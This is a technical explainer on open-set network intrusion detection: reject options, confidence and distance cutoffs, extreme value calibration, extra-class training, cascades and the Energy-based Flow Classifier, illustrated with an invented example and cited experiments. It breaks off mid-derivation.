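# Rejecting unfamiliar inputs in attack detection: suspicious classes, percentile cutoffs and adaptive thresholds

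## Why an attack detector needs a way to say "none of these"

A network intrusion detection system is software that monitors the traffic on a computer network and alerts security analysts when some of it resembles an attack. Many of these systems use a machine-learning classifier, which learns from traffic that people have already labelled and assigns a label to each new piece of traffic. This works well while new attacks resemble old ones. When they don't, an ordinary classifier still has to pick one of its existing labels, and it may pick "benign". An open-set detector can instead place the input in a separate class, called suspicious or unknown, when no known class fits well enough.

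### Traffic as flows

Reading the contents of every packet is slow on a fast network, and encryption hides much of the content anyway. Many systems therefore work with flows, which are records that summarise the packets exchanged between two endpoints over a period. Systems usually group packets that share the same source address, destination address, source port, destination port and protocol (Rimmer, Nadeem and colleagues, 2022, *Open-World Network Intrusion Detection*). Each record holds measurements such as duration, packet count and byte count, which the classifier uses as features.

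Macko, Pištek and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing the Impact of a Supervised Classification Filter*, estimate that the internet provider behind the public UGR'16 dataset handled about 110 million flows a day, or 1,273 a second.

Flows also lose information. An attack consisting of one malicious web request can produce a flow of ordinary length and size. Thousands of failed logins in a row are unusual even though each one is unremarkable, so designers often add features that count across flows, such as the number of recent connections from the same source.

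### Signatures, profiles and classes

Signature matching compares traffic with patterns taken from known threats. The *Guide to Intrusion Detection and Prevention Systems (IDPS)* (2007), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives the example of a signature that looks for malware in an attachment named "freepics.exe". An attacker can get past it by renaming the file "freepics2.exe".

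Anomaly detection needs no examples of attacks. The system builds a profile of normal activity over days or weeks and alerts on large deviations from it. This lets it catch new attacks, but it also alerts on harmless activity that is missing from the profile. In another example from the NIST guide, a maintenance job transfers large files once a month. If the job did not run while the system was building its profile, it will probably trigger an alert the next time it runs. Wilkie, Hindy and colleagues (2026), in *A Novel Contrastive Loss for Zero-Day Network Intrusion Detection*, think these false alarms make such detectors unsuitable for practical use, and Rimmer and colleagues report that commercial platforms very rarely run anomaly detection on its own.

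A multi-class classifier learns from labelled flows of benign traffic and several attack types, and gives each new flow one of those labels. The label matters because a port scan (a probe for open services on a machine) calls for a different response from a flood of requests meant to knock a server offline. A profile of normal traffic does not identify the type of attack. However, the classifier can only assign classes that were in its training data, and researchers call such a classifier closed-set.

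### What a closed-set classifier does with a new attack

In an invented example, a classifier has three known classes: benign web traffic, port scans and floods. It uses the number of packets in a flow and their average size as features, each on a scale from 0 to 10. In the training data, benign flows centre on (4, 7), port scans on (1, 1) and floods on (9, 1). The classifier gives a new flow the label of the nearest centre. It computes a confidence for each class by taking $e^{-d}$, where $d$ is the distance from the flow to that class's centre, and dividing by the sum over all three classes.

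Now a thief copies a company's customer database out over one long connection. The flow has many packets, all large, and lands at (9, 9). It is 5.4 from the benign centre, 8.0 from the flood centre and 11.3 from the port-scan centre. The classifier labels it benign with 93% confidence.

The arithmetic is correct, but the three confidences have to add up to 100%, so they depend only on how much farther one centre is than another, not on how far away they all are. Other kinds of classifier have the same problem. Cruz, Coleman and colleagues (2017) point out in *Open Set Intrusion Recognition for Fine-Grained Attack Categorization* that classifiers often divide up the whole feature space, including regions with no training examples, so a point far from all the data still falls on some class's side of a boundary. One common way of turning distance from the boundary into a probability even gives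 such points a confidence close to 100%.

An attack labeled "benign" raises no alert. If the database theft had resembled the flood attacks more than benign traffic, the system would have raised an alert with the wrong name. An analyst might have lost time on the wrong remedy, but would at least have been looking at the right connection.

In *A Novel Open Set Energy-based Flow Classifier for Network Intrusion Detection*, Souza, Pontes and colleagues (2021) tested closed-set classifiers by withholding one attack type at a time from training. They counted any attack label on the withheld type as acceptable and "benign" as a failure. Their decision tree had an average F1 score of 0.991 on known classes, weighted by class size (F1 combines precision and recall, and 1 is perfect), but it still mistook new attacks for benign traffic. A support vector machine missed the fewest new attacks but was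 also the worst of the four classifiers at telling the known classes apart, so a low number of misses does not by itself show that a classifier is good.

### Why two classes are not enough

Cruz and colleagues argue that replacing the separate attack types with a single malicious class ignores the open-set problem instead of solving it. Every flow is either benign or malicious, but the training examples don't cover every kind of flow. The classifier treats "malicious" as "similar to the attacks in the training data", and a new attack can fall where there are no examples of either class. Merging floods and port scans into one malicious class would not help detect the stolen database, because its nearest centre is still the benign one.

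Experiments support this. Macko and colleagues trained a two-class random forest (an ensemble of decision trees) on UGR'16, which combines real traffic from an internet provider with injected attacks, and left out different attack types in turn. The classifier caught none of the denial-of-service, botnet or spam traffic when that type was missing from the training data. When only the port scans with one attacker and one victim were left out, it still caught all of them, because a similar scan with four attackers and four victims remained in the training data. When both kinds of scan were left out, it caught neither. The scan results come from only 7 and 32 test samples, while the botnet and spam results come from more than 800 each.

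Zaro (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization*, ran a larger test on a corrected version of CIC-IDS2017, a widely used dataset of simulated traffic. Zaro trained four two-class detectors and set each to flag about 1% of benign flows. All four caught at least 99.9% of attacks from families in the training data. On families left out of training, the average detection rate fell to 76.2% for a random forest, 40.2% for XGBoost (another tree ensemble), and 25.8% and 22.8% for two neural networks.

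Detection rates varied widely around these averages. Every model caught distributed denial-of-service attacks without having trained on them, plausibly because the training data still included ordinary denial-of-service attacks. XGBoost caught only 10% of the unseen port scans and 4% of the unseen password-guessing attacks. The random forest detected more than 80% of unseen port scans in two of five runs but less than 26% in the other three, although the runs differed only in their random sampling and initialisation. Two-class detectors can therefore catch unseen attacks, but mostly those that resemble attacks in the training data, and sometimes by chance.

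### The reject option

Open-set recognition drops the assumption that the training data contains every class. Scheirer, Rocha and colleagues formalised the problem for computer vision in *Toward Open Set Recognition* (2013) as one in which knowledge of the world is incomplete at training time and unknown classes can turn up later. According to Geng, Huang and Chen in *Recent Advances in Open Set Recognition* (2018), a classifier in this setting must classify the seen classes accurately and deal effectively with the unseen ones.

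The usual tool is a reject option, a rule that lets a classifier decline to assign any known class. The idea is older than its use in network security; Chow published a rule for it in 1970. In the form most common in attack detection, the system computes a score $s(x)$ for each input $x$, where a higher score means a poorer fit to the known classes, and compares it with a cutoff $t$:

$$m(x) = \begin{cases} \text{suspicious} & \text{if } s(x) > t \\ h(x) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

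Here $h(x)$ is the label the closed-set classifier would give. In the invented example, the score can be the distance to the nearest centre. With a cutoff of 4, an ordinary page load at (5, 6) scores 1.4 and keeps its benign label. The stolen database scores 5.4 and goes to the suspicious class.

With the extra class there are nine possible outcomes:

| Input | Labelled benign | Labelled as a known attack | Labelled suspicious |
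|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | Correct | False alarm | False alarm |
| Known attack | Missed known attack | Correct if the type is right | Caught, but without its name |
| Novel attack | Miss | Alert with the wrong name | Correct |

The false alarm rate is the share of benign inputs in either of the two alarm columns. The miss rate is the share of novel attacks labelled benign. Novel attacks given the wrong attack label should be counted separately, because they still raise an alert. The rejection rate is the share of all inputs labelled suspicious.

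Suppose a test contains 10,000 benign flows and 200 flows from a novel attack. The detector labels 30 of the benign flows as known attacks and 70 as suspicious, a false alarm rate of 1%. It labels 120 of the attack flows as suspicious, 50 as benign and 30 as port scans, so it misses 25% of them and identifies another 15% as the wrong attack. In total, it labels 190 of the 10,200 flows as suspicious, a rejection rate of 1.9%. Raising the cutoff would make it label fewer benign and attack flows as suspicious, which would reduce false alarms but increase misses.

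Open-set classifiers can also lose some accuracy on the known classes. Cruz and colleagues compared two support vector machines on KDDCUP'99, which they used only to check the theory because the benchmark is so old. The ordinary version classified 91.1% of the test records correctly and the open-set version 90.1%. But when accuracy on unknown attack types made up just 7% of the total score, the open-set version scored higher.

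### Two reasons to reject

An input can deserve rejection because it lies between known classes, or because it lies far from all of them. Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, call these ambiguity rejection and novelty rejection. Three flows from the invented example show how they come apart:

| Flow | Position | Distance to nearest centre | Highest confidence | Reason to reject |
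|---|---|---|---|---|
| Page load | (5, 6) | 1.4 | 99% benign | None |
| Burst of requests | (6.5, 4) | 3.9 | 48% benign, 48% flood | Ambiguity |
| Stolen database | (9, 9) | 5.4 | 93% benign | Novelty |

A rule that rejects low-confidence inputs would stop the burst of requests but let the stolen database through, while a distance cutoff of 4 would do the reverse. The survey *Learning and the Unknown* (2019) uses the phrase "uncertain is not unknown" for this distinction.

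Ambiguity and novelty also have different causes. Ambiguity arises where the classes overlap on the chosen features or where the model is too simple to follow the true boundary. Hendrickx and colleagues note that more training data does not necessarily help in either case. Novelty arises because no training set covers every situation, traffic changes, a sensor breaks, or someone built the input to mislead the classifier. Labelled examples of novel inputs are often unavailable.

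Zaro tried the low-confidence rule on tree ensembles trained with several attack classes, again at a false alarm rate of 1%. On average, the random forest detected 67.0% of unseen families and XGBoost detected 52.7%. XGBoost did better than its two-class version, while the random forest did worse. Zaro does not present this as the best open-set methods can do, but it suggests that a confidence threshold alone is a weak defence against new attacks.

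Benign inputs can be novel too. The monthly maintenance job in the NIST guide also sends many large packets, and it could easily land at (9, 9), the same point as the stolen database. Both flows would then score 5.4, and no cutoff could separate them. Macko and colleagues give the examples of a hardware failure and a rush of visitors after a successful marketing campaign. In the test count above, 70 of the 190 suspicious flows were harmless.

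"Suspicious" here means unfamiliar, and someone still has to find out whether the input is an attack. Cruz and colleagues suggest blocking such traffic until an expert has reviewed it, labelled it and used it to train a newer version of the classifier. They are less sure whether new but normal behaviour belongs in the unknown class. Their test protocol treats it as normal because the dataset has only one normal class, though they concede that a working network might need to treat it differently. The outcome table counts flagging it as a false alarm, since an analyst has to spend time on it either way.

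The opposite case, a new attack that looks familiar, is harder to address. Macko and colleagues dropped one class from their experiments, traffic involving addresses on public denylists, because its flow statistics were indistinguishable from the background. Some of that traffic may have been harmless, but a score computed from those features would have been as low for any attacks in it as for the background traffic.

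## Choosing how the classifier rejects

A reject option needs a score, and the choice of score determines which unfamiliar inputs the classifier can reject. The easiest score to obtain is the confidence that an ordinary classifier already produces. Other designs measure distance from the training data, train the classifier on examples of unknown traffic, or split the decision between several models.

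### A cutoff on confidence

Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, derived the best rejection rule for a classifier whose class probabilities are correct. Suppose a wrong label costs 1, a correct label costs nothing and a rejection costs $c$. Let $p$ be the probability of the most likely class. If the classifier gives that label, it is wrong with probability $1-p$, so the expected cost is $1-p$. A rejection costs $c$ whatever the true class is. Rejecting is therefore cheaper when $1-p > c$, and the two options cost the same when $1-p = c$. Charoenphakdee, Cui and colleagues (2020), in *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification*, state the rule so that ties also lead to rejection:

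$$m(x) = \begin{cases} \text{suspicious} & \text{if } \max_y P(y \mid x) \le 1 - c \\ \arg\max_y P(y \mid x) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

In the notation of the reject option, the score is $s(x) = 1 - \max_y P(y \mid x)$ and the cutoff is $c$.

If a wrong label wastes 50 minutes of an analyst's time and a rejected flow takes 10 minutes to review, then $c = 0.2$ and the classifier keeps only labels with a probability above 80%. Charoenphakdee and colleagues point out that the decision is the same whether the probability is 88% or 96%. They also assume that $c$ is below 0.5. With two classes, the top probability is never below 50%, so if $c$ were higher, rejecting a flow would never save time on average.

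Chow also found a relation between errors and rejections. Let $r(t)$ be the rejection rate at cutoff $t$, and $e(t)$ the share of all inputs that the classifier accepts and labels wrongly. Dalitz (2009), in *Reject Options and Confidence Measures for kNN Classifiers*, gives the relation as

$$e(t) = \int_0^t r(s)\,ds - t\,r(t).$$

An operator could therefore work out the error rate without any labels by moving the cutoff and counting rejections. Differentiating gives $e'(t) = -t\,r'(t)$, so the total loss $e(t) + c\,r(t)$ is lowest at $t = c$, as argued above.

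All of this depends on correct probabilities for a complete list of classes, but a novel attack belongs to none of the listed classes. Dalitz notes that Chow assumed a complete list, which leaves ambiguity between classes as the only reason to reject an input.

Even for known classes, a real system has to estimate the probabilities, so Chow's rule is no longer guaranteed to be the best. Dalitz cites work in which a separate cutoff for each class did better. Hendrickx and colleagues recommend choosing the cutoff from measured true and false positive rates instead. Charoenphakdee and colleagues avoid estimating probabilities. They train one binary classifier per class to output yes only when the probability of its class exceeds $1-c$, where $c$ is the rejection cost, and reject an input when every output is no. Because $c$ is part of the training loss, changing it requires retraining.

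### Why softmax can be confident far from the data

Most neural classifiers produce a number $z_i$ for each class, called a logit, and convert the logits to probabilities with the softmax function:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change the softmax probabilities. Logits of 10, 5 and 0 give the top class a probability of 99.3%, and so do logits of −90, −95 and −100. If low logits mean that no class fits well, softmax removes that information.

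The invented classifier from the previous section shows the effect if it computes its confidences from $e^{-d^2/20}$ instead of $e^{-d}$, which leaves its labels unchanged. The squared distance from an input $x$ to a centre $\mu_i$ is $|x|^2 - 2\mu_i \cdot x + |\mu_i|^2$. The term $|x|^2$ is the same for every class, so softmax cancels it, and what remains is linear in $x$. The confidence now rises as the stolen database moves outward:

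| Flow | Position | Distance to benign centre | Confidence in "benign" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Page load | (5, 6) | 1.4 | 78% |
| Stolen database | (9, 9) | 5.4 | 85% |
| Twice as far out | (18, 18) | 17.8 | 93% |
| Ten times as far out | (90, 90) | 119.5 | 99.995% |

Values above 10 occur when a flow is larger than any in the training data. With a rejection penalty of 0.2, Chow's rule would reject the ordinary page load and accept the theft.

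Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that ReLU networks, a very common type of neural network, have the same defect. A ReLU network divides the input space into regions and computes a linear function plus a constant within each one. An input that moves away from the origin in a straight line eventually stays in a single region. The logits then change at constant rates, and in almost every direction the gap between the largest and the rest keeps growing, so the confidence approaches 100%.

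*A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) adds that confidence cannot become arbitrarily high when inputs have a bounded range, as image pixels do. Byte counts have no natural upper limit, although a system can clip them. For bounded inputs, Hein and colleagues also proposed a training method that searches around artificial noise inputs for the points where confidence is highest and lowers it there. On images, this reduced confidence far from the training data with little effect on the original task.

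Softmax confidence can also fail to separate known from unknown classes in real traffic. Dahanayaka, Ginige and colleagues (2023), in *Robust open-set classification for encrypted traffic fingerprinting*, trained neural networks to recognise websites, videos and voice commands from encrypted traffic. These classifiers face the same problem of unknown classes as attack detectors. In one test on Netflix videos, softmax confidence was above 0.999 for almost all the known flows and more than half of the unknown ones.

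A confidence cutoff can still be useful. Averaged over five ways of dividing the Netflix videos into known and unknown, it rejected 79% of unknown flows while the classifier labelled 85% of known flows correctly. It had rejected only 72% of unknown flows before Dahanayaka and colleagues increased dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of the network to reduce overfitting. Accuracy on known classes without rejection was almost the same with both settings.

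Other scores also work on a trained network. ODIN divides the logits by a constant before softmax and slightly alters the input, which usually raises confidence more for inputs from known classes. GradBP measures how strongly the network's weights would change if training continued on the input. Meiri, Dubin and colleagues (2025) compared the two on network traffic in *Out-Of-Distribution Is Not Magic*. On a benign-or-malware task with a rejection rate of 30%, GradBP rejected 82% of unknown flows and 12% of known ones, while ODIN rejected 66% and 18%. ODIN did better on a task with eight benign applications, rejecting 70% of unknown flows and 20% of known ones, compared with 59% and 22% for GradBP. At a rejection rate of 10%, the two performed almost equally on both tasks.

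### A distance or density test

A distance test uses the information that softmax cancels. The classifier first picks a class $\hat{y}$. The detector then measures how far the input is from the centre $\mu_{\hat{y}}$ of that class's training examples, and rejects it if

$$d(x, \mu_{\hat{y}}) > t_{\hat{y}}.$$

This needs labelled examples of the known classes but no examples of unknown traffic. A nearest-neighbour version averages the distances to the $k$ closest training examples, which suits classes that form several clusters. Some scores also divide by the distance between neighbouring training examples to allow for local crowding. Dalitz reports that a score of this kind failed to find outliers in one set of experiments, and later worked only on a particular dataset with very few examples per class.

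A density test estimates how common inputs like $x$ are in the training data and rejects $x$ if they are rare. A Gaussian mixture model does this by describing the data as a sum of bell-shaped clusters. The Local Outlier Factor compares how crowded the data is around $x$ with how crowded it is around $x$'s neighbours. The Energy-based Flow Classifier of Souza and colleagues is also a density test.

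Hendrickx and colleagues explain why an ordinary classifier cannot recognize unfamiliar inputs. It learns $P(y \mid x)$, the probability of each class given the input, and most such classifiers have no information about $P(x)$, the probability of the input itself. A separate density test estimates $P(x)$ and works with any classifier, including one already in use. However, estimating density over many features requires a very large training set or strong assumptions. The test's unfamiliarity score must also keep rising outside the training data. If it levels off at the highest value found in training, any cutoff will either reject nothing or reject some of the training examples as well.

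Classes also differ in spread. If port scans all lie within 0.5 of their centre and benign flows within 3.5 of theirs, a distance of 3 is ordinary for a benign flow but very odd for a port scan. A shared cutoff of 4 would accept both. In *MalRAG*, Luo, Liu and colleagues (2025) criticise two earlier detectors, CADE and ICE-CP, which reject a flow when it is too far from every known class centre. They describe such methods as dependent on hand-tuned cutoffs and sensitive to variation within classes.

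Dahanayaka and colleagues set each class's cutoff at the 90th percentile of distances for correctly classified validation examples, measuring distance between logits instead of raw features. They also tried dividing the distance to the predicted class by the sum of distances to neighbouring classes. In the invented example, this ratio is 0.11 for the page load, 0.28 for the stolen database and 0.38 for the burst of requests halfway between benign traffic and floods. A cutoff of 0.2 would reject the stolen database because it is unfamiliar and the burst because it is ambiguous.

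The ratio gave their best overall results, with 95% to 98% of known flows labelled correctly and 74% to 89% of unknown flows rejected. However, the accuracy on known flows looks too high for the procedure they describe, because a 90th-percentile cutoff should reject about a tenth of those flows.

### Extreme value calibration

A distance of 5.4 is hard to interpret by itself. Extreme value theory, which studies the largest and smallest values in a sample, offers a way to turn it into a probability. The designer takes the training examples farthest from a class centre, called the tail, and fits a Weibull distribution to their distances. The probability that an input at distance $d$ still belongs to the class is then

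$$P_{\text{in}}(d) = \exp\!\left[-\left(\frac{d-\nu}{\lambda}\right)^{\kappa}\right] \quad \text{for } d > \nu,$$

and 1 for smaller distances. Here $\nu$ marks where the tail starts, $\lambda$ sets its width and $\kappa$ its shape.

Suppose the fit for benign traffic gives $\nu = 2$, $\lambda = 1.5$ and $\kappa = 2$. The page load, at distance 1.4, has a probability of 100%. A flow at distance 3 has 64%, and the stolen database, at 5.4, has 0.6%. Each class has its own curve and the probabilities don't have to add up to 100%, so all of them can be close to zero. The detector rejects an input when its highest probability is below a chosen level.

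Cruz and colleagues tested the W-SVM, a support vector machine built on this idea. Its probabilities fall toward zero away from the training data, which provably limits open space risk, the risk of assigning known classes in regions that contain no training examples. Platt calibration, the common method for converting SVM scores to probabilities, leaves the probabilities of distant points close to 100%.

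Their test used KDDCUP'99, whose records describe connections by 41 features. Its labels name individual exploits, some of which occur only in the test set. Removing duplicates reduced the training set from 4.9 million records to 1,074,974 and the test set from 311,029 to 77,216. They then kept only one in a hundred records from the two largest training classes and dropped classes with fewer than 20 examples. They numbered categories arbitrarily, then scaled every feature to between 0 and 1. Treating categories this way is questionable for a method that depends on distance, because it makes some categories closer together than others for no reason.

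When both machines could reject inputs with a probability below a cutoff between 0.1 and 0.3, each reached 91.5%, and the ordinary machine's small lead disappeared. More than 95% of the test records came from known classes, so better rejection could raise the overall result only slightly unless records from unknown classes were given extra weight. Cruz and colleagues still had to choose a probability level and did not study how to choose it, although they present the method as an alternative to ad hoc cutoffs.

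OpenMax applies the same idea to neural networks, using the distance between an input's logits and the average logits of its predicted class. In Dahanayaka and colleagues' traffic experiments, it rejected more unknown flows than a softmax cutoff on the two video datasets and fewer on the other three. The simple per-class distance test did about as well as OpenMax. Weibull calibration makes a cutoff easier to interpret, but there is little evidence here that it detects many more unknown inputs.

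### A trained extra class

A designer can also add "unknown" as a class and train the classifier to recognise it. With $K$ known classes, the network has $K+1$ outputs and labels an input suspicious when the extra output is the largest. This classifier needs no separate score or cutoff, but its training data must include either background traffic from outside the known classes or synthetic outliers.

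The objection to training on background traffic is that no collection of it can represent every future attack. Dalitz argues that nobody knows the distribution of the unknown class, so training data cannot provide an estimate of it. The classifier learns to recognise the background examples it has, but a new attack may resemble a known class more than it resembles any of them.

Dahanayaka and colleagues tested this by using a fifth of the classes as background and keeping them separate from the unknown classes in the test. Each table cell gives the percentage of known flows labelled correctly, then the percentage of unknown flows rejected.

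| Traffic | Softmax cutoff | Per-class distance | OpenMax | Extra class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Websites over Tor (AWF) | 87 / 88 | 89 / 85 | 87 / 88 | 82 / 25 |
| Websites over Tor (DF) | 91 / 85 | 88 / 84 | 89 / 84 | 95 / 97 |
| YouTube videos | 89 / 89 | 92 / 88 | 92 / 91 | 99 / 45 |
| Netflix videos | 85 / 79 | 85 / 85 | 83 / 83 | 96 / 47 |
| Voice commands | 87 / 62 | 86 / 66 | 87 / 59 | 96 / 35 |

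The extra class was the best design on one dataset but rejected fewer than half of the unknown flows on the other four. On the video and voice data it also rejected fewer known flows, which explains part of the gap. On the AWF websites it rejected fewer unknown flows and more known ones. Dahanayaka and colleagues plotted the network's outputs for one division of the YouTube data and found that those for an unknown video were close to those for a known video and far from those for the two videos used as background.

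Results look much better when the background data comes from the same source as the test data. Meiri and colleagues trained their extra class on flows from the datasets that also supplied the unknown test traffic. On the benign-or-malware task, it rejected 86% of unknown flows and 2% of known ones, a better trade-off than ODIN or GradBP achieved at a rejection rate of 30%. On the application task, it rejected only 54% of unknown flows. Its overall rejection rates were 23% on the first task and 12% on the second, and it had no cutoff for adjusting them.

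Koch, Riess and Köhler (2023), in *LORD*, examined the objection more closely, using photographs and faces. On the CIFAR-100 image collection, for example, they used 60 classes as known, 20 as background and 20 as unknowns that appeared only in the test. They compared three ways of training with the background:

- putting it all in one extra class
- giving every background example a class of its own
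- using it only as counterexamples, to show each known class what lies outside it, and then rejecting with a cutoff

Training with the background classes improved results by up to about 30% when the test included those classes. The gains were generally smaller on entirely new classes, and some classifiers got worse. A neural network trained with counterexamples improved on both kinds of test. The network could fail badly with a single extra class. On one face dataset with only three training images per known person, it labelled most inputs unknown.

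Background data can help with classes that it doesn't contain, particularly when used as counterexamples. But a test that reuses the background classes will exaggerate the benefit. The experiments also leave out a difficulty specific to security: an attacker can choose behaviour that resembles a known class.

Synthetic outliers avoid the need to collect background data. Koch and colleagues made them by mixing the features of two examples from different known classes in roughly equal parts and labelling the mixture unknown. For one classifier, the Extreme Value Machine, these mixtures worked at least as well as real background images. They made a nearest-neighbour classifier perform worse, apparently because a mixture of two classes can overlap with a third. Discarding mixtures too close to any class centre solved that problem.

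Mixing known examples covers the gaps between classes but not the space outside them. In the invented example, the point halfway between the benign centre (4, 7) and the flood centre (9, 1) is (6.5, 4), where the ambiguous burst of requests lies. Training on such points would help the classifier reject the burst. However, the stolen database at (9, 9) is 5.6 from this midpoint and only 5.4 from the benign centre, so a nearest-centre classifier would still call it benign.

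An extra class can be designed to cover inputs far from the training data. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) proposes such a class for ReLU networks and proves that it eventually dominates the known classes as inputs move farther away. An extra logit that grows with the square of distance would have this effect, because the logits of the known classes grow at most in proportion to distance. The guarantee applies only to inputs that are far enough away, and an attack only moderately different from normal traffic may not be.

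### A cascade of filters

Instead of asking one model to sort all traffic, a cascade first separates benign from abnormal flows and then sorts the abnormal ones. With a score $s_1$ for distance from benign traffic and a score $s_2$ for distance from known attacks, the rule is

$$m(x) = \begin{cases} \text{benign} & \text{if } s_1(x) \le t_1 \\ h(x) & \text{if } s_1(x) > t_1 \text{ and } s_2(x) \le t_2 \\ \text{suspicious} & \text{if } s_1(x) > t_1 \text{ and } s_2(x) > t_2 \end{cases}$$

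where $h(x)$ now chooses only among known attacks. A novel attack that gets past the benign filter can still receive the wrong attack name, but it can no longer be labelled benign. The benign filter trains on normal traffic alone, while the rest of the system needs labelled attacks.

In *MI²DAS*, Lian and Guerra-Manzanares (2026) built a cascade of filters for industrial devices such as networked sensors and controllers. The filters run on equipment close to the devices, and a central server handles updates. They tested the cascade on Edge-IIoTset, a dataset with normal traffic and 14 attack types, after removing features such as IP addresses that would reveal the network's layout.

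The best benign filter tested, a Gaussian mixture with two components, flagged every attack and 9.5% of normal flows. Its cutoff was the 5th percentile of likelihood, so it would have flagged about 5% of normal flows if the test traffic had matched the reference traffic. A one-class support vector machine, which draws a boundary around the normal data, also flagged every attack, but it flagged 41% of normal flows.

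The filter was sensitive to attacks in its training data. When Lian and Guerra-Manzanares added one attack for every 100 normal flows, the two-component mixture flagged 11.2% of normal traffic, and the share flagged by a four-component version rose from 9.9% to 38.1%. This matters in practice because an organisation that trains on its own traffic can rarely be sure that the traffic contains no attacks.

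Lian and Guerra-Manzanares tested the filter that separates known from unknown attacks with 1 to 13 known types, trying every possible combination, including 3,432 ways of choosing seven. A Gaussian mixture correctly accepted 81.3% of known attacks on average, and the Local Outlier Factor rejected 88.2% of unknown attacks. These figures come from different models, so they do not show that one filter can achieve both. The researchers suggest combining the models but did not test this.

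A random forest then classified the known attacks by type, with an average F1 score of 0.941 across classes. The server can later add new types by giving rejected flows provisional labels. When four types were known at the start and the other ten were added at once, the best method reached an accuracy of 0.8995 and an F1 score of 0.8859. The abstract gives 0.8995 as the F1 score, but the detailed results list it as accuracy.

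These tests examined each stage separately. The filter for unknown attacks received only attack traffic, but in use it would also receive benign flows that the first filter had wrongly flagged. If 10,000 benign flows and 100 attacks arrived in the same period, the first filter would wrongly flag 950 of the benign flows, and these would outnumber the attacks at the next stage by more than nine to one. The results do not show how this filter would classify those benign flows.

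The benign filter also does not use known attacks. The burst of requests in the invented example is 3.9 from both the benign centre and the flood centre. With a cutoff of 4, the cascade would label it benign without comparing it with floods.

### Data, cost and control

A team that has a working classifier and no background traffic can combine a confidence cutoff with a distance test and reject any flow that fails either one. Hendrickx and colleagues describe this as a simple way to cover both ambiguity and novelty. With the original $e^{-d}$ confidences, the combination would reject both the burst of requests and the stolen database. But the false alarms of the two tests add up, except where both flag the same flows.

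Hardware can also affect the choice of rejection method. Dahanayaka and colleagues converted their networks from decimal numbers to 8-bit integers so that the models could run on network switches. After the conversion, the share of unknown voice-command flows that OpenMax rejected fell from 59% to 19%, while the share that the per-class distance test rejected rose from 66% to 69%.

| Design | Training data | Computing cost | Can the rejection rate change after training? |
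|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence cutoff | Labelled known classes | Almost nothing beyond the classifier | Yes, unless the rejection cost is part of the training loss |
| Distance or density test | Examples of known classes | Low with class centres; higher with nearest neighbours, which require comparisons with stored examples | Yes |
| Extreme value calibration | Labelled known classes, with enough examples to fit each tail | One Weibull fit per class, then a short calculation per flow | Yes |
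| Trained extra class | Known classes plus background traffic or synthetic outliers | Retraining the classifier; almost nothing extra per flow | Not when the largest output decides; yes with a cutoff on the extra class's probability |
| Cascade | Normal traffic for the benign filter, labelled attacks for the rest | Several models to train and run, though most benign flows stop at the first | Yes, through two cutoffs |

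## A worked design: the Energy-based Flow Classifier

The Energy-based Flow Classifier is a density test with a separate model and cutoff for each known class. Pontes, Souza and colleagues introduced it in *A new method for flow-based network intrusion detection* (2021) as a one-class detector that learns from benign flows alone. Souza and colleagues then built a multi-class version with a suspicious class.

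Both versions adapt the Potts model from physics, which describes how particles in a crystal influence one another, by replacing the particles with the features of a flow. A flow's score under a class's model is called its "energy", and it is higher the less the flow resembles that class's training examples.

### Counting values and pairs of values

The method relies on counting, so each feature must have a limited number of possible values. The classifier sorts continuous features such as duration into numbered bins that hold roughly equal numbers of flows. It also numbers the values of categorical features such as protocol. Every feature uses the same range, from 1 to $Q$, even if it has fewer distinct values.

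Binning discards information about extremes. For CIDDS-001, a dataset of simulated and real traffic, Pontes and colleagues put all flows above 5,000 bytes in one bin. A flow carrying the stolen customer database from the earlier example would get the same byte value as a 6,000-byte web page, and stealing more data would not raise the flow's energy through that feature. The flow could stand out only through its other features or an unusual combination of values.

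For each class, training starts by computing two sets of frequencies. The first, $f_i(a)$, is the share of the class's training flows in which feature $i$ has value $a$. The second, $f_{ij}(a,b)$, is the share in which feature $i$ has value $a$ and feature $j$ has value $b$.

A few thousand flows cannot contain every possible combination. The classifier therefore adds pseudocounts, which have the same effect as mixing in flows with random feature values:

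$$f_i(a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha) f_i(a) + \frac{\alpha}{Q}, \qquad f_{ij}(a,b) \leftarrow (1-\alpha) f_{ij}(a,b) + \frac{\alpha}{Q^2}$$

The weight $\alpha$ lies between 0 and 1. Pseudocounts prevent zero frequencies, which would cause problems in later steps that take logarithms of the frequencies and invert a matrix built from them. Souza and colleagues used 30 bins and a weight of 0.5, so half of every frequency comes from random values. If a feature has only three real values, 45% of its total adjusted frequency goes to the 27 values that never occur.

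A lower weight may work better. In *EFC*, Luz (2025) trained the one-class version on benign traffic from CICIDS2017 and tested it on CICDDoS2019, a dataset of distributed denial-of-service attacks. The F1 score was 0.84 with a weight of 0.1, 0.44 with 0.5 and 0.33 with 0.9. When Luz swapped the datasets, the scores for the same weights were 0.69, 0.60 and 0.58. However, low weights made training on CICIDS2017 impossible with more than 30 bins. Luz did not use cross-validation, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

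### From frequencies to energy

Many probability distributions could match these frequencies. Pontes and colleagues choose the one with the highest entropy, which adds no structure beyond what the frequencies require. It has the form

$$P(x) = \frac{e^{-H(x)}}{Z}, \qquad H(x) = -\sum_{i<j} e_{ij}(x_i, x_j) - \sum_i h_i(x_i).$$

Here $H(x)$ is the energy of flow $x$, and $Z$ is a constant that makes the probabilities of all possible flows add up to 1. The coupling $e_{ij}$ is high when two feature values tend to occur together in the training data. The local field $h_i$ accounts for how common a single value is, apart from the effect of the couplings.

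The classifier estimates the couplings from the covariance matrix

$$C_{ij}(a,b) = f_{ij}(a,b) - f_i(a) f_j(b),$$

whose entries are positive when two values occur together more often than chance would predict. It then inverts the matrix and changes the sign:

$$e_{ij}(a,b) = -(C^{-1})_{ij}(a,b).$$

The inversion separates direct links from indirect ones. For example, if byte count rises with packet count, and packet count rises with duration, byte count and duration will be correlated even if neither directly affects the other. The inversion removes this indirect correlation.

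The local fields come from a second approximation, which replaces each feature's neighbours with their average:

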